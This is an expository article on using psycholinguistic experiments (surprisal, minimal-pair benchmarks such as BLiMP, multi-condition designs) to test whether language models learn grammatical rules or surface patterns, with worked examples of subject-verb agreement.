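# Psycholinguistic and cognitive-psychology experiments on language models: telling generalised knowledge from surface patterns

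## How an experiment designed for people is run on a language model

Psycholinguistics uses experiments to study how people produce and understand language, and cognitive psychology does the same for memory, reasoning and judgement. Over the decades, the two fields have produced many sentences and short stories written so that a reader's response shows something about what the reader knows. Since about 2016, researchers have been giving these materials to language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, and drawing conclusions about what the models have learned. Such experiments are easy to run, but a model can produce the right answer in ways that the original designers, who had people in mind, had no reason to rule out.

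### What a language model computes

A language model is a system trained on text to assign probabilities to the next piece of text, or to a missing one. After the words "cream and", it gives every item in its vocabulary a probability, and these add up to 1. "Sugar" should get a high one. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* (Trott, Michaelov and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain the simplest way to estimate such a probability. An n-gram model counts how often "cream and sugar" occurs in a large body of text and divides that by the count for "cream and". This method fails for phrases that the text doesn't contain. If "feed my iguana" never occurs, the estimate for "iguana" after "feed my" is zero or close to it, even if the text often mentions people feeding their snakes.

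Neural networks, which have replaced n-gram models for most purposes, do better here. They represent each vocabulary item as a list of numbers, and training adjusts the lists so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Some of what the network learns about "snake" then carries over to "iguana". Present-day models therefore generalise beyond their training text in some sense, but it is much less clear what sort of generalisation this is and how far it reaches.

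A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An automatic procedure fixes the list of tokens in advance, largely by how often strings of characters recur, and token boundaries may differ from those a linguist would choose. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model still widely used in psycholinguistics, splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", while a standard scheme for annotating English splits it into "do" and "n't". Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), who point out this difference in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, think experimenters should choose the unit and state their choice instead of using the model's units by default. In practice, most researchers work with words and calculate a word's probability by multiplying the probability of its first token by that of its second given the first, and so on. Some drop items to avoid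 the problem. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, discarded six of the 40 contexts in one human study because a word she needed was not in the model's single-word vocabulary.

Her model, Google's BERT, also differs from GPT-2 in that it fills a gap using the words on both sides, while GPT-2 works from left to right. Trott and colleagues give the pair "She used a spoon to stir the tea" and "She used a spoon to slice the onion". Unlike a model such as BERT, a left-to-right model assigns "spoon" the same probability in both sentences, because the words before it are the same. A left-to-right model is usually the natural choice for comparison with people who read word by word.

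For almost every result in this field, it matters whether the model is a base model, trained only to predict text, or has been trained further. Developers usually train a base model on examples of instructions with suitable responses (instruction tuning), and often on people's rankings of its answers, until it behaves like an assistant. Trott and colleagues recommend base models for studying how much the statistics of text can teach, because the rankings bring in what the rankers know about the world. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that instruction-tuned models often predict human reading times worse than base models do.

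The further training also affects how an experimenter can ask a question. They can ask an assistant directly which of two sentences is grammatical, which yields a prompted judgement. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, notes that base models appear unable to give such judgements, although their probabilities do separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. A researcher who only asked a base model would wrongly conclude that it cannot tell the two apart.

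### Surprisal, and what it stands in for

Researchers seldom work with raw probabilities. They convert them into surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word *w* in its context *c*:

S(w | c) = −log₂ p(w | c)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is in base 2. A word with a probability of 0.25 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and a word with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of about 6.6 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. Surprisals add where probabilities multiply, so the surprisal of a word with several tokens is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. If the first token has a probability of 0.5 and the second, given the first, has a probability of 0.02, their surprisals are 1 and about 5.6 bits. The sum is about 6.6 bits, which matches the whole word's probability of 0.01. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*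 (2026), a study of reading in Chinese, follows the literature in computing word surprisal this way.

The oldest of several measures of how expected a word is to people is the cloze task, in which they fill in a blank in a sentence. The cloze probability of a word is the share of people who choose it. One item that Ettinger took from a human study describes a man who cannot get the red colour off his face after a kiss and asks the woman to stop wearing that ____. Nearly everyone writes "lipstick". Across the items in that study, the expected word had an average cloze probability of 0.74. The average was 0.004 for wrong words of the same kind, such as "mascara", and 0.001 for words of another kind, such as "bracelet". The task is impractical for comparing the probabilities of very unlikely words. Distinguishing "banana" from "cassowary" after "I purchased a" would require answers from many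 millions of people, according to Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*.

Two other measures are taken while people read. One is reading time, which experimenters measure by tracking eye movements or by having readers press a key to reveal each word. The other is the N400, a change in electrical activity at the scalp about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. It tends to be larger the worse the word fits its context. The N400 often agrees with cloze probability, but the two sometimes differ because people filling in a blank have time to think, and the N400 occurs too early to reflect that thinking.

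The theoretical reason for using a model's output in place of these human measures is surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008. On this theory, the effort of processing a word grows with its surprisal for the reader. A model's surprisal therefore estimates a quantity that reading times also reflect. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) explicitly treat surprisal as the analogue of human reading time in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*.

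A good deal of evidence links surprisal to reading times and to the N400, a brain response. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) compared surprisal from more than two dozen models with reading times from three collections of text, controlling for word length and frequency. For most of the models, each additional bit of surprisal went with roughly the same increase in reading time. *Strong Prediction* (Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues, 2024) tested surprisal from GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, against the N400. Surprisal accounted for all the variation in the N400 that cloze probability, plausibility and relatedness to the context could explain.

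However, surprisal underestimates how hard people find syntactically complex sentences, and the newest and most accurate models fit reading times less well than some weaker ones. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared three small models with human completions of 3,085 sentences, and the best correlation with cloze probability was about 0.45. This moderate correlation is enough to justify using surprisal as a measured response to compare across sentences, but hardly enough to treat a single value as if a person had produced it.

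### Conditions, items and predictions

Researchers can learn little from a single surprisal value. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical sentence without a sensible meaning, may well get a tiny probability from a model just because its words rarely occur together. To deal with this, psycholinguists write the same item in several conditions that differ in one factor and compare the responses.

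Futrell and colleagues wanted to know whether a model keeps track of being inside a subordinate clause. "As the doctor studied the textbook" cannot stand alone; a main clause has to follow. Each of their items came in four versions:

| | Second clause follows | Sentence stops |
|---|---|---|
| With "as" | As the doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office. | As the doctor studied the textbook. (ungrammatical) |
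| Without "as" | The doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office. (doubtful) | The doctor studied the textbook. |

Each column compares a sentence with "as" to one without it. In the left-hand column, the measured words, "the nurse walked into the office", are the same in both rows, so any difference in their surprisal must be due to "as" rather than to their length or rarity. A model that has the rule should give these words a lower surprisal when "as" came first. In the right-hand column, it should give a higher surprisal to ending the sentence after "textbook" when "as" came first.

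There were 23 items on this pattern. Any one of them might give the expected result because of an accident of wording, such as a strong association between doctors and nurses, but such accidents should average out over the set. All four models that Futrell and colleagues tested passed the first comparison, but only two passed the second. In the other two, "as" made a second clause more likely but not necessary, which the left-hand column alone would not have revealed. One of the two that failed was trained on about 800 million tokens of text, roughly nine times as much as one of those that passed.

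Stating the prediction beforehand keeps the researcher from finding a pattern afterwards and calling it the rule. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, made this a standard format, with 34 sets of sentences, typically of 20 to 30 items each. Each prediction is a list of inequalities between surprisals, and in most sets an item counts as correct only if every inequality holds. Guessing scores about 25 per cent. They also designed most of the sets so that a 5-gram model, which uses only the four preceding words, cannot beat chance. This model serves as a baseline because it lacks the rule by construction, so if it passes a test, the test can be passed without the rule.

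One type of test uses minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and the other not. An example is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" instead of "are". The model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Another type uses word-prediction items, which leave a blank where the best word depends on a particular kind of information. For example, "A robin is not a ____" tests whether the model takes negation into account when the candidates are "bird" and "tree".

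Vignettes are short descriptions of a situation followed by a question. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3 one of the best known in psychology, which describes a woman called Linda as outspoken, bright and politically active, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or both a bank teller and an active feminist. The first must be at least as likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Many people pick the second, and so did GPT-3. Experimenters usually use the model's written answer to a vignette, whereas the other two families of experiments rely on probabilities.

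### Knowledge of language or theory of mind and brain

Researchers run these experiments either to find out what a model knows or to test whether it is a plausible account of human processing, and a result can be useful for one purpose but not the other. Ettinger says explicitly that she is doing only the first. Human experiments suit her purpose because their items are designed so that a correct prediction depends on a particular piece of information. She could conclude that BERT is good at category membership and bad at negation without taking a view on how people handle either.

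The second aim is to use the model as a theory of the human mind, or as part of one. A model can fail at this by predicting words better than people do. In Oh and Linzen's example, "Elvis Presley was born in the city of ____", a large model is likely to give "Tupelo" a high probability, while many readers have no idea which city it is. That counts as a success in a test of the model's knowledge, but as an error if the model is meant to represent those readers.

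Agreement with people also doesn't show that a model works the way they do. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, ran 54 models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks and found that models can show an effect in the same direction as people while making different errors. Trott and colleagues give the example of a photovoltaic cell, which responds to brightness but isn't a good model of the eye. They argue that even when a model's surprisal fully explains a human effect, this shows only that the statistics of text are sufficient to produce the behaviour, and people may produce it in another way.

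Researchers disagree about how much linguistics should take from language models. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) holds that the models do not replace linguistic theories but do reveal things about language and force a rethink of some approaches. Lupyan goes further. If a model uses language well enough to pass for a person but does not conform to minimalist syntax, the current form of Chomsky's theory of grammar, he counts that against the theory. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) is more cautious and assumes no likeness between the inside of a model and the mind. On this view, a model can still help to test claims about what is possible in language learning, such as the claim that no learner could acquire a certain rule without some inborn equipment. That argument works only if the model has really acquired the rule, so this has to be established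 first.

### What a correct answer is evidence of

An experimenter can usually assume that human participants have not seen the items before, but a model's training text may contain the experiment itself and textbook discussion of its results. GPT-3 gave the answer about Linda that people typically give, but accounts of the problem also report that answer. Binz and Schulz concluded that they could not tell from vignettes alone whether the model was reasoning or repeating its training text. Even when a model has not memorised an item, its answer can have several explanations. A model might prefer "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" because it has a rule about subjects and verbs, because "keys" and "are" often occur near each other, or because the sentence resembles others with a plural verb.

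These explanations all predict the same answer on the test item, but their predictions can differ on new items. A rule about subjects applies to a newly coined noun, while a habit formed on the word "keys" may not. This matters because people use test results to predict how a model will handle new cases. Someone who picks a model for its score on a test of moral reasoning expects it to cope with new dilemmas. But *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that such a test may only measure the retrieval of word patterns that go with ethical language, in which case the score doesn't show how the model will handle an unfamiliar dilemma.

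## Minimal pairs: what a difference in probability shows about grammar

To score a minimal pair such as the one about the keys to the cabinet, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each sentence and counts the pair as correct if

P(The keys to the cabinet are on the table) > P(The keys to the cabinet is on the table)

The model's score is the share of pairs it gets right, so guessing yields 50 per cent. Some researchers compare only the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". With either method, the two sentences share almost all their words, so a rare noun or a long sentence lowers both probabilities by a similar amount.

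### From one verb to 67 datasets

In an early study of this kind, Tal Linzen and two colleagues (2016) took sentences from English Wikipedia and switched the verb between singular and plural. This method works for subject-verb agreement but not for much else. In 2018 Rebecca Marvin and Linzen wrote sentence templates instead, which let them test reflexive pronouns such as "themselves" and words such as "any", though with fewer than 200 vocabulary items. *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), extended the idea to 67 datasets of 1,000 English pairs each, with a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. A script fills each template with words labelled for properties such as number or whether a verb takes an object. Some of the resulting sentences are odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but both sentences in a pair share the oddity.

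To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people choose the better sentence in five pairs from each dataset. The majority picked the intended sentence in 96.4 per cent of the pairs, and individuals picked it in 88.6 per cent of their choices. People in such a task report acceptability, or how natural a sentence seems. Acceptability depends on plausibility and truth as well as grammar, so *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) treats grammaticality and acceptability as linked but distinct.

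GPT-2 scored 81.5 per cent on the whole benchmark. A 5-gram model scored 61.2, so a fair number of items can be answered without grammar, a problem the next section discusses. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, tested six open base models with one to nine billion parameters, and all of them scored between 75 and 80 per cent. The table compares three of these models with GPT-2 and individual people, in per cent. In each example, the second version is ungrammatical.

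| | Example | People | GPT-2 | OLMo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / herself. | 97.5 | 99.6 | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| Determiner and noun | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs. | 92.2 | 93.3 | 93 | 91 | 93 |
| Subject and verb | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla. | 90.9 | 89.0 | 88 | 82 | 83 |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark. | 90.0 | 78.3 | 73 | 72 | 65 |
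| Polarity items | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over. | 88.1 | 78.9 | 72 | 68 | 71 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys. | 86.6 | 71.3 | 64 | 75 | 62 |
| Islands (limits on what a question can pick out) | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 84.9 | 70.6 | 72 | 70 | 65 |

Recent models write better English than GPT-2, but their BLiMP scores don't reflect this. GPT-2 already scored close to people on most kinds of agreement, and scores in the other categories have hardly changed since. (The scoring differs slightly, because Wang and colleagues divide each sentence's log probability by its number of tokens.) Larger models don't score much better either. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilt all 67 datasets with new words. On the version with common words, Llama-3.1 scored 75.7 per cent with 8 billion parameters and 75.9 with 70 billion,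 and the larger of two Qwen2.5 models did slightly worse than the smaller.

Models score below 100 per cent partly because some benchmark labels don't match human judgement. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) examined the 348 BLiMP pairs that people had judged and found 19 (5.5 per cent) in which no more than half of the judges chose the intended sentence. In one pair, "James is pleasant to flee from" is labelled acceptable and "James is apt to flee from" unacceptable, but the judges split evenly. Ten open models scored between 66 and 83 per cent on the 348 pairs by probability. Tang and Qu instead asked three commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, which sentence was more natural. These models agreed with the human majority on about 94 to 95 per cent of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people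 did.

Using such models to clean up the benchmarks would make the benchmarks worse. On English and Quebec French pairs combined, the ten open models scored 18.9 points lower on items that an AI validator rejected but most people accepted than on items the validator let through. Deleting everything the validator rejected raised the models' average score by 5.6 points, whereas deleting the same number of pairs at random left it unchanged. The validator and the tested models apparently share some preferences, so the cleaning removes items on which models and people differ.

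Researchers have built similar benchmarks for Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Dutch, Turkish and other languages, and one collection, MultiBLiMP, covers agreement in 101 languages. The results vary more than in English. Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMP-RO*, tested 50 phenomena of Romanian. People scored 96 per cent on the hand-written items and two small models trained on Romanian scored 90 and 92, while two much larger multilingual models scored 82. In Quebec French, by contrast, *QFrBLiMP* (2025) found that accuracy rises with model size. As in English, models do better on agreement than on some other phenomena. The six models in *BLiMPPI* (2026) averaged 96.3 per cent on MultiBLiMP's Dutch agreement pairs but 87.9 on Dutch polarity items, where individual models ranged from 69 to 96.

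Even good agreement scores depend on which verbs the test includes. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, imagine a model that prefers "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" but also prefers "exists" to "exist". It would get full marks on a test containing only "be". They therefore put over a thousand verbs into each sentence frame. GPT-2's score on BLiMP's subject-verb frames fell from 91 to 75 per cent when every verb counted equally. The lower score may understate GPT-2's grasp of agreement, because the model reads only left to right and "The officer experience" could be the start of "The officer experience is overwhelming". But the score also fell, from 90 to 73, for BERT, which uses the words on both sides of the gap. The errors were concentrated in verbs to which the models gave low probability in the context, so they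 are rare in text the models generate, but a general rule of agreement should cover those verbs too.

### Four conditions instead of two

A model can satisfy a single inequality without using the grammar being tested. If it always gave "are" a higher probability than "is", it would pass the cabinet item regardless of the subject's number. The 34 sets of sentences that Hu and colleagues published in 2020 guard against this by requiring inequalities to hold jointly, comparing surprisal only at the critical words. For agreement, the model must give the correct verb form a higher probability after both "The farmer near the clerks" and "The farmers near the clerk", so a model that always favours the same form fails.

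Their sentences with "any" show how the conditions divide the work. In its most common use, "any" is a negative polarity item, which means that it needs a negation in a suitable position. Roughly, the negation has to belong to the main clause and not sit inside a phrase that modifies the subject. Each item crosses two choices:

| | Relative clause with "the guard" | Relative clause with "no guard" |
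|---|---|---|
| Subject with "No" | No managers that respected the guard have had any luck. | No managers that respected no guard have had any luck. |
| Subject with "The" | The managers that respected the guard have had any luck. (ungrammatical) | The managers that respected no guard have had any luck. (ungrammatical) |

The measured word is "any", and a model passes the item only if three things are true:

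- In the left-hand column, "any" is more probable in the upper sentence. The sentences differ only in their first word, so the frequency of "any", or of "have had any", cannot explain the difference. The model might still be using a crude pattern in which "any" becomes likelier after any negative word.
- In the right-hand column, "any" is again more probable in the upper sentence. Both sentences contain "no guard", so the mere presence of a negative word no longer tells them apart.
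- "Any" is more probable in the upper left sentence than in the lower right one. Each has exactly one "no", and in the ungrammatical sentence it stands closer to "any". A model that goes by the number or the nearness of negative words fails here.

Five of the 24 possible orders of the four probabilities satisfy all three conditions, so a model that ordered them at random would pass about 21 per cent of the items. Hu and colleagues print 5/32, which seems to be a mistake. Most of the models they tested did particularly badly on the sets about polarity items and reflexives. The original GPT-2 and its larger version did best on these sets, as on every other type of sentence.

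Some sets compare differences between surprisals. Readers of "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home" stumble at "found", because they have taken "kicked" for the main verb. Writing "who was kicked" prevents the mistake and should make "found" less surprising. But the extra words "who was" could have that effect for some unrelated reason. To measure that, the set includes "The child forgotten in the chaos", where "forgotten" cannot be a main verb and "who was" has no ambiguity to remove. The prediction is that "who was" helps more with "kicked":

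S(found after "kicked") − S(found after "who was kicked") > S(found after "forgotten") − S(found after "who was forgotten")

Across the 34 sets, how well a model predicted ordinary text was a poor guide to its score. The type of model mattered more than the amount of training text. One type, which learned from sentences and their parse trees, matched a plain word-sequence model trained on about 100 times as many tokens.

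### The case against reading grammar off probabilities

All these designs treat a difference in probability as evidence about grammar, but linguists have long insisted that probability and grammaticality are separate. Chomsky pointed out in 1957 that neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor its reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", was at all likely to occur, yet speakers accept only the first as grammatical. He expected that if word strings were ranked by their statistical resemblance to English, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be "scattered throughout the list". The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models, and that this makes them unsuitable as theories of what speakers know.

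In 2024 Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther applied the objection to minimal pairs themselves. People can reject an ungrammatical sentence without seeing a corrected version beside it, so a model that can do so only by comparison differs from them. If a model's probabilities reflected grammaticality, they argued, some threshold should separate the grammatical sentences above it from the ungrammatical ones below.

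### Message and grammar as two sources of probability

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, agree that no probability threshold can separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones, and they show why. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so only finitely many strings can have a probability above any given positive value. But English has infinitely many grammatical sentences, because there is no longest one. So if a model gives even one ungrammatical string a probability above zero, infinitely many grammatical sentences must be less probable than that string. A model could avoid this only by giving every ungrammatical string a probability of zero, but it would then be a bad model of real text, which contains mistakes.

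Their positive argument starts from how text comes about. A writer has a message *m* and puts it into words, either following the grammar (*g* = 1) or making an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a string *s* adds up all the ways in which it could have arisen:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

The sum runs over every message and both values of *g*. P(m) is how often people have that message to convey, P(g | m) is how often they get the grammar right or wrong when conveying it, and P(s | m, g) is how likely the string is given that message and that value of *g*.

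Three assumptions make the formula usable. Each message has exactly one grammatical string. Errors happen with a small probability ε, which varies little from message to message. Each error is one of K possible slips, all about equally likely.

Now take a grammatical string *s* with the message *m*. If the writer makes no error, *m* always comes out as *s*, which contributes (1 − ε)P(m). Slips in expressing other messages could also produce *s*, but they add very little. Since ε is small,

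P(s) ≈ P(m)

An ungrammatical string *s′* that is one error away can arise only by mistake. The writer must have *m* in mind, make an error, and make this one out of the K possible:

P(s′) ≈ (ε/K) P(m)

Dividing the first probability by the second cancels P(m) and leaves K/ε. If one message in a hundred is expressed with an error, and there are ten possible errors, the grammatical string is a thousand times as probable as its partner, no matter how probable or improbable the message is.

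For a grammatical string *s* and an unrelated ungrammatical string *u*, the messages do not cancel:

log P(s) − log P(u) ≈ [log P(message of s) − log P(message of u)] + log(K/ε)

With the same figures, the last term is about 10 bits. If the message of *s* is a million times rarer than that of *u*, the bracket subtracts 20 bits, and the ungrammatical string gets the higher probability even in a model that has learned the grammar perfectly. The same can happen in a carelessly built pair. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, but people refer to someone as "he" far more often than they write about anyone named Cordelia.

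Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings formed by combining "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 gives these a lower surprisal on average than the other five, but it gives "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People seldom have reason to mention several moons. Although the two strings differ by only one letter, they don't convey the same message, because "The moon emerge" is far more likely to be a slip for "The moon emerges" than for "The moons emerge".

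### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues tested the framework's three predictions on about 280,000 pairs from existing English and Chinese collections. They used GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 for English, and a Chinese GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter Chinese Llama-3 for Chinese.

The first prediction is that the log probabilities of the two members of a pair should be correlated across pairs, since both depend on the same message. This correlation should weaken as the members differ more in meaning. The researchers found a strong correlation in both languages and with every model, and it was generally weaker for pairs that were less similar in meaning. They estimated this similarity with a separate sentence-comparison model.

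The second prediction is that, within a pair, the gap between human ratings of the two sentences should follow the gap in log probability. The test used 1,883 English pairs, mostly example sentences from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook, minus the pairs whose sentences differed most in wording. The two gaps correlated in both languages. In English the correlation weakened for poorly matched pairs, as predicted, but in Chinese there was no clear sign of this.

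The third is that grammatical and ungrammatical sentences should be hard to tell apart by probability when they are pooled. Separation was measured as the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. It never exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency, although the same models got about 80 per cent of the English minimal pairs right. Wang and colleagues found an even larger gap within BLiMP, where their models chose correctly in 75 to 80 per cent of pairs, but separation was only 0.58 to 0.62 when the same sentences were unpaired.

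Results from *FreqBLiMP* also fit this account. When White and Arase replaced common content words with ones that occur less than once in six million words, sentence probability dropped steeply in every model, but accuracy on the pairs fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. Rare words make the message improbable for both members of a pair.

This answers the demand for a threshold well, but it is much weaker evidence that the models have grammatical rules. A model that only counted short word sequences would probably pass the first and third tests too, because it would give similar probabilities to two sentences that share most of their words and would separate pooled sentences badly. Also, *g* is a variable in the process that produced the text. A network could reproduce the resulting probabilities without anything inside it that corresponds to *g*, so Katzir's complaint is still unanswered. Wang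 and colleagues looked directly for something inside a model that does correspond to *g*. They found that a simple classifier reading the model's internal states sorts unpaired sentences better than the model's probabilities do, which a later section discusses.

### How far the assumptions hold

The derivation assumes one string per message, which looks false because English offers both "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents". Hu and colleagues get around this by counting the choice of construction as part of the message. This preserves the derivation but stretches the meaning of "message". P(m) now also reflects how common a construction is, and a model can strongly prefer one of two grammatical sentences. People also show such preferences. Popa and colleagues included 20 Romanian items in which both sentences were grammatical but one sounded more natural.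 Participants chose the expected sentence 97.1 per cent of the time, about as often as they chose a grammatical sentence over an ungrammatical one (96 per cent). The size of a preference therefore doesn't show whether a rule is behind it, so that information has to come from the linguist who wrote the pair.

The assumption that errors are rare is safer, at least for deciding which sentence should be more probable. The ratio K/ε stays above 1 even if half of all attempts go wrong, but its size depends on how often people make the error. People often write sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", where a plural noun next to the verb misleads them, and a model trained on their text should give that error a higher probability than one nobody makes. A small gap in probability may therefore mean that the model has not fully learned the rule, or that it has correctly learned how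 often people break it.

In practice, most problems arise when the two sentences in a pair express different messages. BLiMP's agreement pairs keep the same words and change an ending, so the messages are close. Its argument-structure pairs often swap one verb for another. "Rose wasn't boasting Mark" is unlikely to be a failed attempt at "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark", and a model's choice between them partly depends on how often people disturb and boast. A perfect model of English text could get some of these pairs wrong, which may be one reason why scores have not improved with better models.

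A partial remedy is to correct each sentence's score for its words and its length. The best-known correction, SLOR, subtracts the log probability that the words would have on frequency alone and divides by the number of tokens *N*:

SLOR(s) = [log P(s) − Σ log p(w)] / N

In 2017 Jey Han Lau and two colleagues compared several such formulas with human ratings of single sentences, and SLOR did best. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) notes that their best network reached a correlation of 0.53 with the ratings, and that a correction of this kind was needed to get reasonable correlations. SLOR removes the effect of rare words but not the effect of strange combinations of common words.

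But mismatched words cannot explain all the low scores. "Which bikes is John fixing?" and "Which is John fixing bikes?" contain the same words, and the three recent models in the table still score 13 to 20 points lower than people on BLiMP's island pairs.

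## Memorised items, surface patterns, analogies and rules

A minimal pair shows which of two sentences a model prefers, but not why. The model may have memorised the sentence, followed a pattern in word order, drawn an analogy with similar sentences, or applied a rule. Experimenters can separate at least some of these explanations by choosing suitable test sentences.

### Four explanations of one correct answer

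A model may give "The dogs sleep" a higher probability than "The dogs sleeps" because it has memorised the item. In that case, its training text contained the sentence or a piece of it, which can be as short as the word pair "dogs" and "sleep", and the model reproduces what it stored. A stored pair doesn't help the model with pairs that weren't in the text.

A surface pattern is a regularity in how words are ordered or which words occur together. One example is "make the verb agree with the nearest noun before it", which a learner can follow without any notion of a subject. This pattern covers new combinations of words, but it can give the wrong verb form when the nearest noun isn't the subject. Researchers often call a surface pattern a shortcut when it is enough to pass a test.

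In analogical generalisation, the model treats a new case like the stored examples it most resembles. If it has seen "The cats sleep" and "The dogs rest", it may produce "The dogs sleep" because that sentence resembles both.

A rule applies to categories. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (Wei, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) writes the English subject-verb agreement rule as NUMBER(subject) = NUMBER(verb). This rule covers every subject, including a newly coined noun, as long as the learner knows whether the noun is singular or plural. Analogy also extends to new nouns, so it is the hardest alternative to tell from a rule. The main difference is that analogy should do worse on a noun that resembles few known nouns or the wrong ones, and a rule should not. Experiments with invented adjectives (described in a later section) have found signs of analogy in word formation.

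Researchers have to ask whether a model has memorised or generalised separately for each capacity, and sometimes for each kind of sentence. In 2026 language models proved theorems that nobody had proved before, which they can't have done just by repeating their training text. The same models may still answer the Linda problem from memory. Even within grammatical agreement, a model may have memorised the most common pairs and work out the rest in some other way.

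### What each learner does with agreement

In the table below, a learner chooses between "sleep" and "sleeps", and "sleep" is always correct. The learner that stores word pairs picks the form it has seen most often with one of the nouns in the sentence.

| | Test sentence | Stored word pairs | Nearest noun | First noun | Analogy | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent noun | The dogs sleep. | right | right | right | right | right |
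| Distracting noun | The dogs near the car sleep. | right | wrong | right | varies | right |
| Rare noun | The okapis sleep. | guesses | right | right | varies | right |
| Noun after a fronted phrase | Near the car the dogs sleep. | right | right | wrong | varies | right |
| All of these difficulties | Near the car the okapis by the gate sleep. | guesses | wrong | wrong | varies | right |

The results of analogy vary because they depend on which examples the learner has stored and what it counts as similar. Analogy gives the correct verb in "The okapis sleep" if "okapis" most resembles "zebras", and the wrong one if it most resembles "giraffe". The two noun patterns and the rule give the correct verb only if the learner knows that "okapis" is plural, which will matter for the effects of word frequency.

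A learner that makes the verb agree with the first noun fails only on sentences with a fronted phrase, and many tests have none. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, point out that the subject is the first noun in all six of BLiMP's subject-verb datasets, including the two with a distracting noun. GPT-2 could therefore have scored its 89 per cent on these datasets without any notion of a subject. Requiring a model to satisfy several inequalities at once doesn't solve the problem. Hu and colleagues' test does this with "The farmer near the clerks" and "The farmers near the clerk", and the subject comes first in both.

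Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, show how a single type of network can turn into several of these learners. They trained small networks on artificial English in which the nouns in each sentence were either all singular or all plural, as in "by the swimmer the singer by the dancer sings". Every training sentence therefore fitted the nearest-noun pattern, the first-noun pattern and the rule equally well. In test sentences such as "By the climbers the driver by the writers hunts", the rule gives "hunts", but both noun patterns give "hunt".

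What Hobbs and McCoy varied was how predictable a verb's subjects were. They ranked the 30 nouns that could serve as a verb's subject and gave the noun at rank *r* the probability

f(r) = K / r^α

where K makes the probabilities add up to 1. With α = 0, each noun has a probability of about 3 per cent. With α = 1.4, the commonest subject takes about 40 per cent, and with α = 3 about 83 per cent. For each verb they also held back ten nouns, which never occurred in the same training sentence as that verb.

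When the test used familiar pairs and all nouns had the same number, every network scored about 100 per cent, whatever the value of α. On the harder tests, networks trained on very varied subjects handled new pairs but failed when the other nouns differed in number from the subject. They had apparently sorted the nouns into singular and plural without learning which noun mattered. Networks trained on very predictable subjects handled distracting nouns when the pair was familiar, but did poorly on new pairs. Only networks trained at around α = 1.4 could handle new pairs and distracting nouns together, with almost no errors.

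At the right level of variety, these networks learned the rule from facts about which words occur together, so such facts do not always compete with the rule. Hobbs and McCoy then measured α in 2.8 million subject-verb pairs from adults' speech to children and got 1.43. They say this shows that the strategy could work for children, not that children use it.

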